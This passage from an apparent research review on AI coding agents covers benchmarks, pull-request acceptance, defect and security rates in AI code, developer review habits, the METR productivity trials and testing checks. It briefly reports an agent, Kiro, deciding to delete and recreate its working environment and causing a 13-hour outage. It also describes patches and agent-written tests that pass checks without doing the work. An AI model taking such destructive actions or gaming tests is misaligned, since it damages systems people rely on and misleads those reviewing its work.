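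The Kotlin leaderboard includes one mixed set-up on multi-file work, in which JetBrains' Junie combines Claude Opus 5.5 with GPT-6 Luna. It succeeded on 69.7% of attempts at $0.35 each, 15 points better than Luna alone in Codex and about six points worse than Opus alone in Claude Code, for less than half of Opus's price. But the three set-ups use different harnesses, and the leaderboard doesn't explain how Junie divides the work between the models. Sonnet 5.5 alone came within two points of Junie's success rate for $0.22 per attempt, so a single mid-priced model may be just as sensible.

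A small model may fail to carry out even a good plan. *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (2026) tested two agents working in separate copies of a project. One changed how a component had to be called, while the other worked on code that called it. Their edits merged without a conflict, but the combined program worked only if the second agent had adapted to the change. Without a plan, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5-Codex and the small Claude Haiku 4.5 all failed every time, because the second agent had no way to know about the change. When a planning program supplied that information, the two large models succeeded every time and Haiku 60% of the time.

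## Do the same faults appear in software that people ship?

Agents' mistakes do reach real software, but field studies have produced conflicting results on whether AI-written code is worse than human code. Researchers have found undefined variables, insecure code and failures to use existing helper functions in agents' contributions to public projects. One online service had an outage because a language model changed a single word. The field studies measure agents and developers together, because developers decide which tasks to delegate and can repair the code before anyone else sees it.

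### How many agent pull requests do projects accept?

Most of the evidence on acceptance comes from AIDev, a collection of 932,791 pull requests that five coding agents made on GitHub up to the end of July 2025. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues, 2026) covers the 33,596 from projects with more than 100 stars (GitHub's equivalent of likes). Those projects had merged 71.5% of them. *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (Nakashima, Ishimoto and colleagues, 2026) uses much the same set, but leaves out pull requests that were still open and adds 6,149 closed ones with no agent label.

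| Author | Merged, as a share of all pull requests | Merged, as a share of closed ones |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 82.6% | 85.8% |
| Cursor | 65.2% | 74.6% |
| Claude Code | 59.0% | 71.3% |
| Devin | 53.8% | 55.5% |
| GitHub Copilot | 43.0% | 55.0% |
| Human | not given | 82.6% |

Copilot's rate is 12 points higher in the second column only because that column excludes pull requests still awaiting a decision. *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports a rate of 68.0% for Copilot, but it counts only closed pull requests in projects with certain licences, and only those that somebody other than the creator had reviewed or commented on. The same agent can therefore look mediocre or fairly good depending on which pull requests researchers count.

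About 77% of the five agents' closed pull requests were accepted, not far below the human rate. But Codex made two thirds of those pull requests, and the acceptance rate for the other four agents was only 58%.

A comparison within the same projects is fairer, since some projects accept almost everything. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) compared pull requests from the same projects and developers, and found acceptance rates of 83.8% for Claude Code's and 91.0% for human ones. The sample included 567 Claude Code pull requests in 157 projects, according to *Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests* (2026). All of these figures are for agents from before Claude Sonnet 4.5, so they are weak evidence about the acceptance rates of current ones.

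Coding agents do best on routine work. In Ehsani and colleagues' data, projects merged 84% of the agents' documentation changes, 64% of their bug fixes and 55% of their performance improvements. Each of the five agents had a higher merge rate for documentation than for bug fixes, so the difference doesn't come from one agent doing most of the easy work.

The size of a change matters less than the benchmarks suggest. In a randomly chosen pair of one merged and one unmerged pull request, the unmerged one has more changed lines about 58% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. On RoadmapBench, by contrast, success fell by more than half between the smallest and largest upgrades. Developers may avoid giving agents large tasks they expect the agents to fail, or split those tasks up first, and either would hide much of the decline. Failed automated checks were a stronger warning sign than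 size, and each additional failure lowered the odds of a merge by about 15%.

### Why do projects reject them?

Many rejections have nothing to do with the code. Ehsani and colleagues sampled 600 rejected pull requests and found that 228 had received no meaningful human attention and 142 duplicated other work. Another 99 failed the project's build or tests, and reviewers called 34 incorrect or incomplete.

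Estimates of how often the agent was at fault for a rejected pull request vary widely. Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, attributed 35.7% of 353 rejections to clear agent failures and 31.2% to ordinary workflow reasons, such as duplication or inactivity. The rest had no visible reason. In *On the Use of Agentic Coding*, technical problems explained only 4.4% of 92 rejections, or four pull requests.

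The results vary partly because researchers accept different evidence. Peralta and colleagues counted failed tests as an agent failure, while Nakashima and colleagues looked for reasons in the review discussion. Nakashima's team found no stated reason for 69.0% of 545 rejected agent pull requests and 62.4% of 109 human ones. Reviewers blamed bugs or broken compatibility for 1.1% of the agent rejections and 0.9% of the human ones. They criticised the design of human work more often (5.5%, against 0.9% for agents), but too many rejections had no stated reason for this to show that agents design software better. The maintainers in METR's study, by contrast, had to give a reason for each rejection.

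Some reasons for rejection appeared only for agents' pull requests. Seven of Claude Code's 109 rejected pull requests were too large to review, and 32.1% of Devin's rejections were for inactivity, which fits the fact that Devin tends to close its own neglected pull requests.

Code can also be merged without a reviewer judging it. Peralta and colleagues read 364 merged pull requests, and 79.1% showed no sign that a reviewer had asked for or made any changes. Reviewers did so in 15.4%, mostly to add tests, fix the set-up of automated checks or enforce house style. They asked for or made changes in 29 of 49 pull requests from Copilot but only 1 of 167 from Codex. Codex's high acceptance rate may therefore partly reflect lighter review, or developers may have checked its work before they opened the pull request.

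Review has become more common since then. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that the share of agent pull requests merged without review fell from over half early in its observation period to about 12% by February 2026, slightly below the 14% rate for human pull requests. Where projects skipped review, they skipped it for 69% of agents' test changes and 25% of their bug fixes, so they were probably judging which changes were risky.

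### Do reviewers see agents missing the wider codebase?

Reviewers sometimes point out existing code that an agent overlooked, but they do the same for people. Farrag (2026), in *Reviewing Beyond the Change*, analysed 92,042 review comments on agent pull requests in 2,034 projects, from December 2024 to September 2026. A program checked whether each comment named something that already existed in the project but lay outside the change. In one case, an agent had written documentation around one function, and the reviewer suggested featuring another that the project used more often.

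About 6.5% of the comments named such code. The true share is probably higher, because the program recognises only some references. The odds rose by 35% for every tenfold increase in the number of code files, which is consistent with contributors missing more in larger projects. However, human pull requests in the same projects showed a similar rise, and Farrag found no robust difference between the two groups. A reviewer who names such code may also be making a suggestion rather than a correction, so the comments are only indirect evidence of faults.

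### Defects and security flaws

The largest comparisons of human and AI code use code that nobody shipped. Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori (2025), in *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code*, took 507,044 human functions from GitHub and had three models write their own versions from each function's short description. There is no doubt about who wrote what, but the models never saw the surrounding project and no developer corrected their code. The models were also old, and the ChatGPT version dated from April 2023. These are the shares of functions in which automatic scanners found at least one problem:

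| Author | Python: defect | Python: security flaw | Java: defect | Java: security flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 55.5% | 5.6% | 34.3% | 3.0% |
| ChatGPT | 38.7% | 8.0% | 35.3% | 8.2% |
| DeepSeek-Coder | 61.0% | 8.0% | 69.9% | 19.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 62.5% | 5.7% | 27.2% | 6.1% |

The security result is fairly consistent, since every model did worse than the human developers in both languages, though Qwen was only barely worse in Python. The defect result is less consistent, and it also depends on which patterns the scanner is set to flag as defects. Nearly half of the warnings about human Python code came from a single rule against using another class's internal parts, which experienced developers often do on purpose.

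The same researchers extended the study to 787,562 functions and added C code in *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo, 2026). AI code again had more security findings than human code in Python and Java, and more severe ones, but human code had more of the severe memory errors in C. The researchers also gave Claude Opus 4.8 600 tasks, picked from those most likely to cause trouble. Scanners found defects in about two thirds of its solutions and security problems in about a third. Because of how the tasks were picked, these rates are much higher than we should expect in ordinary work.

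The findings differ for code from real projects. Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories*, searched for comments such as "generated by ChatGPT" and worked out which function or file each comment described. They matched 36,855 functions and other small units, and 7,471 whole files, with human code of similar length written in the same project before its first known use of AI. In a manual check of 100 functions, 87 were confirmed as AI-generated.

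The AI code triggered fewer warnings than the human code, 10.0 per thousand lines compared with 13.6. The rate of high-risk warnings was practically the same. Counting warnings per line may make AI code look better than it is, though. If an agent needs about 35% more lines than a person to do the same job, the difference in total warnings disappears. The researchers matched the code by length, so this study can't show whether agents need that many more lines.

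The two research groups disagree about severe security problems in all three languages that both tested. Mao and colleagues found more high-risk warnings in AI code for C and fewer for Python and Java, while Improta and colleagues found the reverse. The groups used different scanners, and developers had selected and edited the code in only one of the studies, so neither result is enough to conclude that AI code is more dangerous in a particular language.

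### Faults that stayed in public projects

In *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) tracked individual faults after they entered a project. They used explicit labels, such as an agent's email address or a line crediting the agent as co-author, to identify 302,579 AI-written commits in 6,299 projects. They scanned the code before and after each commit to separate new problems from old ones.

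About 9% of the commits introduced at least one problem. Most of the 484,366 problems affected maintainability, such as unused variables, and 6.0% were errors that could make the program fail. Those errors came from only 1,650 commits, about one in 180. The agents removed slightly more maintainability problems than they added, but introduced about 1.5 times as many security problems as they fixed.

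Two of the errors in shipped projects were in locally plausible code. In firecrawl, a popular tool for collecting web pages, Devin passed `cache=cache` to a function, although the surrounding code never defined `cache`. Python raises an error for this only when the line runs, and the maintainer took 42 days to fix it. In Intel's librealsense, Copilot replaced a number with the named constant `DEVICE_INIT_SLEEP_SEC`, which is normally good practice, but never gave the constant a value. That error lasted more than three weeks.

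In the projects' latest versions, 22.7% of the problems remained. The study has no comparison with human code, where problems can also last for years. Liu and colleagues deliberately left this comparison out because developers often use AI without labeling it. They also found that their scanners had raised false alarms in about 14% of the cases checked by hand.

### Duplication, rework and reverted changes

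In Mao and colleagues' field sample, 14.3% of the lines in AI code were duplicates, compared with 27.6% in human code. This seems to conflict with the copying in SlopCodeBench, but agents in that benchmark wrote and extended whole programs, while Mao and colleagues studied pieces of code that developers chose to keep and label. Their tool for finding duplicates also searches for copied text, so it could miss existing logic that an agent rewrites in different code. Balepur and colleagues' experiments suggest that agents would repeat logic this way.

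The AI code did need more changes over the following 30 and 90 days, and it took longer to settle. A small number of cases accounted for most of the extra changes. The difference was small in the first week, so a short study would have missed it. Some of the difference could come from the choice of human code, which the researchers took from periods when a project's size was stable. Code written in such a period probably needs fewer changes, whoever wrote it.

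However, *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (Khosravani and Mockus, 2026) found that developers reverted, or completely undid, commits from two of three agents less often than human commits. They reverted 1.1% of Claude Code's commits and 1.6% of human commits in the same projects. For Aider, the figures were 0.17% and 0.90%. Developers reverted OpenHands's commits more often than human commits, at 1.38% compared with 1.03%.

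Task choice alone could produce differences of this size. Suppose developers revert 1% of easy changes and 4% of hard ones, whoever wrote them. If 90% of agents' changes are easy and only 50% of people's are, developers will revert 1.3% of agents' changes and 2.5% of people's, even though both do equally well on changes of the same difficulty. Developers do seem to give AI more of the easy work. *AI Code in the Wild* (2025), which used a detector to label code in GitHub's top 1,000 projects, found AI mainly in tests, documentation and the simple code that connects components, while people still wrote most of the core logic.

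Khosravani and Mockus also checked which commit had last changed a file before a person fixed a bug in it. Claude Code had made that commit only a third as often as expected from its share of the project's commits. They treat this as evidence against the idea that AI introduces more defects. But if the calculation includes fixes from before a project adopted the agent, those fixes would automatically lower the ratio. And if developers ask the agent to repair its own bugs, those repairs don't count as human fixes.

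Mislabelled AI code is a problem for all of these comparisons because it makes the AI and human groups look more alike than they are. Khosravani and Mockus found 850,157 Claude Code commits by combining several kinds of evidence, but only 28,154 of them came from the agent's own account. A researcher who relied on the account alone would put the other 97% in the human group. Some tools, including Cursor, leave almost no trace in commits.

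### What do companies report?

Evidence from companies consists mostly of individual incidents, which show that a fault can reach customers but not how often it happens. One of the clearest cases comes from the online service sketch.dev in 2025. According to Schneier (2025), in *LLM Coding Integrity Breach*, a language model was moving code from one file to another when it changed a "break" to a "continue". Here is an invented loop with the same fault:

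```python
while True:
    job, error = fetch_next()
    if error:
        log(error)
        break    # the moved copy says "continue"
    run(job)
```

With "break", the program records the error and leaves the loop. With "continue", it immediately tries again, and if the error persists, it repeats forever. At sketch.dev, the endless loop crashed the system. Both words are valid in that position, and the rest of the moved code was mostly identical. According to the company's account, quoted in flyingpenguin's *Let AI Dangle*, the reviewers missed the change because it was so small. The writer had made this kind of mistake long before language models existed.

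Amazon's outages are a much less certain example. In March 2026, Fortune (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that an internal document had listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents, but that the reference was gone by the time of the meeting the document was written for. Amazon replied that none of the recent incidents involved AI-written code and that only one involved an AI tool. In that case, an engineer had followed wrong advice that the tool took from an outdated internal wiki. Outsiders can't settle the matter, because Amazon has the full records and also an interest in defending its tools.

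A separate Amazon incident involved an agent's action rather than faulty code. The Pragmatic Engineer quotes the Financial Times on a 13-hour interruption to a cost calculator, which began when Amazon's agent Kiro decided to delete and recreate the environment it was working in.

The outages at banks and government agencies in November 2026 are not good evidence about generated code. Forlini (2026), in *'A failure of implementation'*, links some of them to hurried repairs of security flaws that AI had discovered. This link is uncertain because Surfing Complexity's *Incidents in the news* found explicit reporting of such repairs for only one incident, at the National Security Agency.

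Surveys can't supply the missing failure rate either. *AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that four in five organisations have had outages because of AI-generated code. A large company that makes thousands of changes could easily have one even if AI-generated code failed less often than human code.

The best evidence on delivery speed comes from open-source projects. Liu and colleagues describe a study by He and colleagues of 807 projects whose configuration files showed that they had adopted Cursor. Development sped up for a while, but the code became more complex and stayed that way. This fits the growing complexity in SlopCodeBench, but the study doesn't show that the complexity caused the speed-up to fade.

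### What would a fair comparison need?

A fair comparison would assign similar tasks at random to developers with and without an agent, as METR did in its trial of developer speed. This would stop developers from keeping the difficult work for themselves. The researchers would have to record who or what wrote each line as it was written, because they can't reliably work this out later. They would also need to count every assigned task, including those where the developer threw away the agent's code or spent an hour repairing it before opening a pull request.

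Researchers would then need to review both groups' code in the same way and track it for several months. The useful measures would be failures, reverts and hours of repair per finished task. Counting them per line would make whichever group wrote more code look better.

Such a trial would have to be large, because serious problems are rare. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as big as the one between Claude Code's revert rate and the human rate, researchers would need about 8,300 changes in each group, even if every change were independent. Only a large company or a group of projects could provide that many, and some companies may no longer have enough human-written code. Anthropic told Fortune (2026) in March that AI generated 70% to 90% of its code. Researchers could instead compare new AI code with a company's older human code, but the older code comes from a different stage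 of the project, and people have had longer to find its faults.

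## How well do developers notice that generated code is subtly wrong?

Developers often miss subtle faults in generated code, but recent experiments give no reliable figure for the share that professionals catch. Most measured other things, such as how long people looked at the code or whether they approved it. In one careful trial, experienced developers misjudged how much AI was helping them.

### Why a fluent patch is hard to check

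People who write their own code know what each line is for. A reviewer has to work out what the code should do before judging whether it does it. Suppose a shop asks an agent to let customers cancel their orders, and the agent adds this function:

```python
def cancel(order):
    refund(order.payment)
    order.status = "cancelled"
    send_email(order.customer, "Your order is cancelled.")
```

Every line is right, and a test of the function would pass. But another file, which the agent didn't touch, contains the program that sends out parcels each night:

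```python
for order in all_orders():
    if order.status != "shipped":
        ship(order)
```

This loop worked as long as every unshipped order was waiting to go out. Now it also ships cancelled orders to customers who have already been refunded. A pull request normally shows only the changed lines and a few around them, so the loop doesn't appear in it. To find the fault, the reviewer has to think to search for other code that reads `order.status`.

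Sometimes the information a developer needs to spot an error isn't in the codebase. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) gives the example of an insurance program that always divides a yearly premium by 365, although the convention is to use the actual number of days in the year. For half of a leap year, a $1,200 premium should come to $600, but the program charges $601.64. The calculation looks sensible to anyone who doesn't know the convention.

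Mistakes in readable code may also be easy to miss, because little prompts reviewers to slow down. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Park and colleagues in which people took about as long to review code with faulty logic as code with correct logic, but looked longer at code that broke a readability rule.

Comments may make errors in generated code harder to notice. Li, Treude and Turel (2025), in *Do Comments and Expertise Still Matter?*, gave 173 programmers AI-written JavaScript with or without comments. The comments affected how closely the programmers' own solutions followed the AI's code, regardless of expertise. Generated comments can contain the same mistake about the task as the code, so the two may match even when both are wrong.

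### How many faults do people catch?

Concern about overconfidence goes back to a 2023 study by Perry and colleagues. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) reports that 47 people in the study did security-related programming tasks, some with an AI assistant and some without. Those with the assistant wrote less secure code but were more confident that it was secure. That assistant is now several generations old, so the result is weak evidence about the security of current models' code. *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* (2026) draws a more lasting lesson from the study, that if people don't ask for security, they will ship whatever the model writes by default.

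*From Preventive to Reactive* (May 2026), a small study of 14 sessions in which developers coded with an AI assistant, is consistent with this. Only two of the 14 participants caught security problems that the task hadn't mentioned. Only one of them did so by reading the code, noticing that a page for editing profiles trusted the user ID sent with the request, so anybody could change another person's profile. The other asked the AI whether there were further concerns, and it pointed out a risk that the participant hadn't considered. With so few sessions, the true share of developers who would catch such a problem by either method could be anywhere from about 2% to 43%.

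*The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (2026) reports a much larger experiment on what makes people accept a wrong change. Singh and colleagues asked 385 participants to accept or reject a proposed revision to some code. The revision was correct or incorrect, the code was simple or complex, and a label attributed the revision to a human or an AI. The experiment included correct revisions because a reviewer who rejected everything would otherwise seem good at detecting faults.

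Participants accepted incorrect revisions more often when the code was complex. This suggests that structural erosion causes harm that benchmarks don't measure. As an agent's functions grow more complex, reviewers may let more faults through, even if the agent can still extend the code. Labeling the code as AI-written had no clear effect, so a label may not be enough to make reviewers catch an AI's mistakes.

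Subtle faults seem easier to repair than to notice. In *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose*, Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues (2026) studied 917 students in an introductory C course who used an AI model to write short programs. When the model's program was correct, the study's software usually replaced it with a version that contained a small bug. Students were more likely to succeed on their next attempt after a planted bug than after a program that was wrong because of a poor prompt. But the course had warned them to expect mistakes, and they knew from a failing test that something was wrong, which a reviewer cannot learn from tests that all pass.

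AI-written reviews don't reliably help developers notice subtle errors either. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) tested 29 professional developers with and without such reviews, and *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) reports that the reviews led experts to find more minor problems but no more of the serious ones.

### Do people read AI code more carefully?

Developers say they are more cautious when reviewing AI-generated code. Rahman and colleagues surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries, asking the same questions about pull requests by people and by AI. Of the respondents, 64.9% said they initially trusted the AI's work less, and 61.1% said they required more evidence before approving it. If some doubt remained after a review, 43.9% said they would block an AI pull request, compared with 19.4% for a human one.

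General surveys also show little trust. According to *IACDM* (2026), 84% of respondents to Stack Overflow's 2025 developer survey had adopted AI tools, but only 3% highly trusted the accuracy of their output. The share with a positive view of the tools fell from over 70% in the two previous years to 60%.

Khojah and colleagues compared such attitudes with behaviour by tracking the eyes of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed four short Python files. People had written all the code, but the researchers labelled some passages as the work of an invented AI tool. Each passage carried the label for some participants and not for others, so any difference in how they reviewed it came from the label.

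Participants looked at labelled code for longer, by up to 60% when it was complex, but the length of their eye movements, which indicates how closely somebody is reading, did not change. The files contained planted faults, but Khojah and colleagues didn't count how many the participants found, so it is unclear whether the extra time helped. They also cite an earlier experiment in which reviewers who believed that a machine had written a patch looked less at the code and more at its tests. That habit wouldn't help reviewers find faults that the tests don't catch.

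Caution may also fade with practice. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who each reviewed at least ten agent pull requests on GitHub between January and July 2025. The share of reviews that ended in approval rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. These rates are low partly because many reviews only leave a comment. Approval of human pull requests in the same projects fell over the period, so reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

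The reviewers' comments on specific lines also fell, from about 1.0 per review in the earliest tenth of their reviews to 0.8 in the latest tenth. Yu and colleagues think this points to habit rather than justified trust. Their argument is weak, because better patches would also get more approvals and need fewer comments. The agents received updates during those months, and the researchers had no separate measure of code quality.

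### Developers who felt faster but were slower

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) reports a METR trial that measured developers' misjudgements about time rather than correctness. The 16 developers had worked on their projects for an average of five years, and the projects averaged over a million lines of code. Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then decided at random whether the developer could use AI for each task.

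The developers completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average. When they could use AI, they mostly chose Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

| | Effect of AI on working time |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | −38% |
| Developers' forecast before the tasks | −24% |
| Developers' estimate after the study | −20% |
| Measured result | +19% |

The developers recorded their own hours, so they probably knew how long they had worked. They misjudged how long the work would have taken without AI. Based on the measured slowdown, a task that took 119 minutes with AI would have taken about 100 minutes without it. A developer who believes that AI cut the time by 20% must think it would have taken about 149 minutes. Some developers found working with AI less effortful, and they may have mistaken easier work for faster work.

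The misperception is better established than the slowdown. Becker and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 2% to 39% for the slowdown. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) reanalysed the data with a method suited to small samples and found an interval of −0.2% to 41.6%, which just includes zero. But even no effect would be far from the 20% time saving the developers thought they had made.

The developers accepted less than 44% of the code the AI generated, and most reported making major changes to clean it up. In the tasks where the researchers analysed screen recordings, developers spent 9% of their working time reviewing and cleaning up AI output.

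There is only weak evidence that developers missed more faults when they were allowed to use AI. After another person reviewed the pull request, developers spent an average of 14.9 minutes on corrections if they were allowed to use AI and 9.7 minutes if they were not. The interval for that 5.2-minute difference, from −0.6 to 12.1 minutes, includes zero. Becker and colleagues judged the two sets of pull requests to be similar in quality.

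This was also a difficult setting for AI. The developers knew their projects very well and reported that the AI lacked unwritten knowledge they used all the time. Becker and colleagues caution that the tools might save a lot of time on small new projects or in unfamiliar code.

### Why the follow-up was hard to interpret

METR began a second study in August 2025 with newer tools, including agents such as Claude Code and Codex. It had 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) published the results in February:

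| Developers | Effect of AI on working time | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Returning from the first trial | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Newly recruited | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both estimates show time saved, but both intervals include zero. METR also considers the estimates unreliable because developers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those who took part said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do by hand. One developer avoided submitting work that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20.

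Withholding tasks from a trial can hide AI's benefit. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take two hours by hand, and AI halves the time for five of them but makes no difference to the rest. Across all ten, AI saves 25% of the time. If the developer withholds four of the five tasks that AI speeds up, the trial includes only six tasks and the measured saving is about 8%.

METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged some people from taking part. Developers running several agents at once found it hard to say how long each task had taken, because they worked on something else while they waited.

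METR thinks the true saving was probably larger than the raw figures suggest, and its *Progress Report* (2026) describes the newer models as producing "material acceleration". This is a reasonable view of the direction of the bias, but it relies heavily on interviews and surveys. The first trial showed that developers' impressions of their own speed can be far from the measurements. METR published no such comparison for the follow-up, so the follow-up doesn't show whether developers have become better at judging how much AI helps them.

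### How experienced developers keep control

Experienced developers reduce the risk of missing errors by limiting the work they give the AI. In *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*, Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025) observed 13 experienced developers at work and surveyed 99 others between August and October 2025. "Vibe" in the title refers to vibe coding, which means trusting the AI and paying little attention to the code.

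Each observed session lasted 45 minutes, and the participants chose their own tasks. Eleven of the 13 were building something new, and all eleven controlled the design, usually by writing the plan themselves. Two had plans of about 70 steps but never let the agent carry out more than six at once. The typical participant gave the agent about two steps per prompt.

Nine participants, all working in their own area of expertise, carefully reviewed every change the agent made. Three others were working outside theirs and didn't necessarily read the code. They watched the agent work, tried out the program and stopped the agent from installing packages they didn't want. The last participant wrote the code himself and used the agent to explain the project. Developers therefore read the code less thoroughly when they were unfamiliar with the area, although testing the program's behaviour may be a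 more sensible check for someone who can't judge the code.

Huang and colleagues didn't check whether any of these participants missed a fault. People may also be more careful when a researcher is watching. One participant said an agent had helped him finish a two-week migration in three days and that he didn't think anyone had found a bug since, but nobody verified this.

The survey covers what developers say they do. Respondents reported having to change the agent's code about half the time, which suggests that it was often nearly right. They also described which tasks they thought suited an agent. The table shows how many of the 99 brought up each kind of task in a favourable or unfavourable way:

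| Task | Suitable | Unsuitable |
|---|---|---|
| Small or simple work | 33 | 1 |
| Following a well-defined plan | 28 | 2 |
| Writing tests | 19 | 2 |
| General debugging | 12 | 8 |
| High-level planning | 13 | 23 |
| Writing code that needs no checking or correction | 5 | 23 |
| Fitting into existing or legacy code | 3 | 17 |
| Complex tasks | 3 | 16 |
| Business rules or specialist knowledge | 2 | 15 |
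| High-stakes or privacy-sensitive work | 0 | 8 |

Huang and colleagues recruited the respondents through AI-related projects on GitHub, so these doubts come from people who mostly like the tools. The respondents' list of unsuitable tasks fits the evidence from benchmarks. One respondent complained that the agent often rewrote functions that the core libraries already had, the kind of duplication that grew in SlopCodeBench.

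Faults in several of these tasks are also the hardest to see in a patch. A reviewer can check a small change by reading it, but checking a business rule requires knowledge that may not be in the code. Keeping such work away from agents therefore protects a project even if reviewers get no better at finding faults. However, the table is a year old, and developers may now delegate more.

### Does relying on an assistant weaken the ability to check it?

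People who use AI to do unfamiliar work learn less about it, at least in the short term. In a randomised experiment, Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, gave 52 programmers two tasks with Trio, a Python library none of them had used. Half had a chat assistant based on GPT-4o that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz on the library without AI.

Anthropic, where Tamkin works, reports that the group with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%. The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17. The largest difference was on questions about debugging, the skill most relevant to noticing that code is wrong. The programmers without AI had run into more errors and had to solve them alone, which probably taught them more.

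The AI group was only about two minutes faster on average, a difference that could easily be chance. But everyone with AI finished both tasks within the 35-minute limit, while four of the 26 people without it did not.

Results varied with how participants used the assistant. The four who had it write everything finished fastest, in 19.5 minutes, and averaged 39% on the quiz. The seven who asked it only about concepts took 22 minutes and averaged 65%. The two who had it write the code and then asked questions about that code scored 86%. These groups are tiny, and participants chose their own approach, so the more curious or capable ones may have asked better questions. Still, some participants clearly learned while using AI.

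The loss may extend beyond programming. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who had asked for AI help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 items a minute without it, compared with 3.86 for those who hadn't asked. This comparison is weaker because those who asked may have been worse at the puzzles to begin with.

Neither experiment tested whether experienced developers lose skills they already have. Shen and Tamkin measured how well people learned something new in about an hour, and their quiz didn't ask anyone to review an agent's patch. METR's follow-up shows that many developers no longer want to work without AI. One said "my head's going to explode" at the thought of doing too much the old way. But developers who strongly prefer to work with AI may still be able to tell when its code is wrong.

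## Which checks catch the errors, and how are they corrected?

Automatic checks catch many errors that people miss, but no single check catches all the faults described so far. Running the code usually gives stronger evidence than having a model read it. In *CR-Bench-v2*, Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) found that the best AI reviewers they tested detected only about a third of known bugs.

The shop's cancellation bug causes the nightly program to ship already refunded orders. It is a useful test case because each check has a different chance of finding it.

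### Existing tests

A project's existing tests check behaviour that somebody once thought important. Running them after each change takes little effort and catches many regressions. They would miss the cancellation bug, in which cancelled orders still ship, because nobody had a reason to test for that before customers could cancel.

*Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) examined agents' patches that had passed the benchmark's tests but behaved differently from the developers' fix. Running all the developers' tests exposed only about 17% of them. The sample was difficult because the benchmark had already filtered out the obvious failures. Also, a patch that behaves differently from the developers' fix isn't always wrong.

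Extra tests can catch some of the errors that earlier tests miss. In *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026), 493 added tests rejected 264 (55%) of 484 patches that had wrongly passed. The tests targeted known wrong patches, so a team that has to guess what might go wrong would probably catch fewer.

### Tests the agent writes

Agents often write tests while they work. These tests can cover new behaviour, but the same model writes the code and the tests, so both may contain the same misunderstanding. An agent that divides a yearly premium by 365 in a leap year will probably write a test that expects the same incorrect daily amount.

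Writing more tests doesn't reliably help agents solve more tasks. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-5.2 created test files on 2.4% of SWE-bench Verified tasks and solved 71.8%, while Kimi K2 Thinking created them on 97.6% and solved 63.4%. The researchers then used prompts to make four models write more or fewer test files. The number of tasks each model solved changed by at most 13 out of 500, and no change was statistically significant.

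The test files contained more statements that print values than statements that check them. Printing helps an agent see what the code is doing, but a printed value can't make a later test run fail. The agents could also run the project's own tests, which may have made new ones less necessary.

Generated tests can also be wrong. When Rajan had a language model write tests to close gaps in training tasks, 65 of the 105 tests with a clear result failed on the correct fix. A team that let such tests block changes would reject many correct ones. Such tests may still be useful as hints, since *REAgent* (2026) reports that imperfect tests substantially improved its agent's repairs.

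### Two FrontierCode checks that a team can copy

Lu and colleagues run the agent's new tests on the old code, where they must fail. A team can do the same with a few commands:

```
git worktree add --detach ../old main   # the code before the change
cp tests/test_cancel.py ../old/tests/
cd ../old
pytest tests/test_cancel.py             # this should fail
```

This catches tests that would pass whether or not the agent had done the work. But a test can also fail on the old code for a trivial reason:

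```python
from orders import cancel
from helpers import make_order

def test_cancel():
    order = make_order(price=50)
    cancel(order)
    assert order is not None
```

The old code has no `cancel` function, so the test fails there as required. It passes on the new code even if `cancel` never refunds anyone. A reviewer can expose the problem by temporarily removing everything inside `cancel` and rerunning the test, since a useful test would then fail.

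*ADAPT* (2026), a tool that generates tests for pull requests, requires each test to fail on the old version of the code and pass on the new one. The researchers still had four people rate a sample of the tests by hand, because meeting this requirement doesn't show that a test would catch a meaningful fault.

FrontierCode's other check limits the scope of a change. It can specify which files an agent may or may not edit, and cap the number of files changed, lines changed and net lines added. For the cancellation feature, a team might allow up to 40 changed lines in `orders.py` and its test file.

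The faulty patch would pass this check because it adds one short function to an allowed file, while a correct patch would fail because it also has to change the nightly shipping program. FrontierCode's maintainers can set sensible limits because they already know a good solution. A team that sets limits before the work begins should ask why a patch exceeds them rather than reject it automatically.

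### Comparing old and new behaviour

Another method is to run the old and new versions of the code on the same inputs and compare the outputs. Nobody has to write down the right answers, so a program can try thousands of random inputs. This works best for changes that should leave most behaviour unchanged, such as refactoring.

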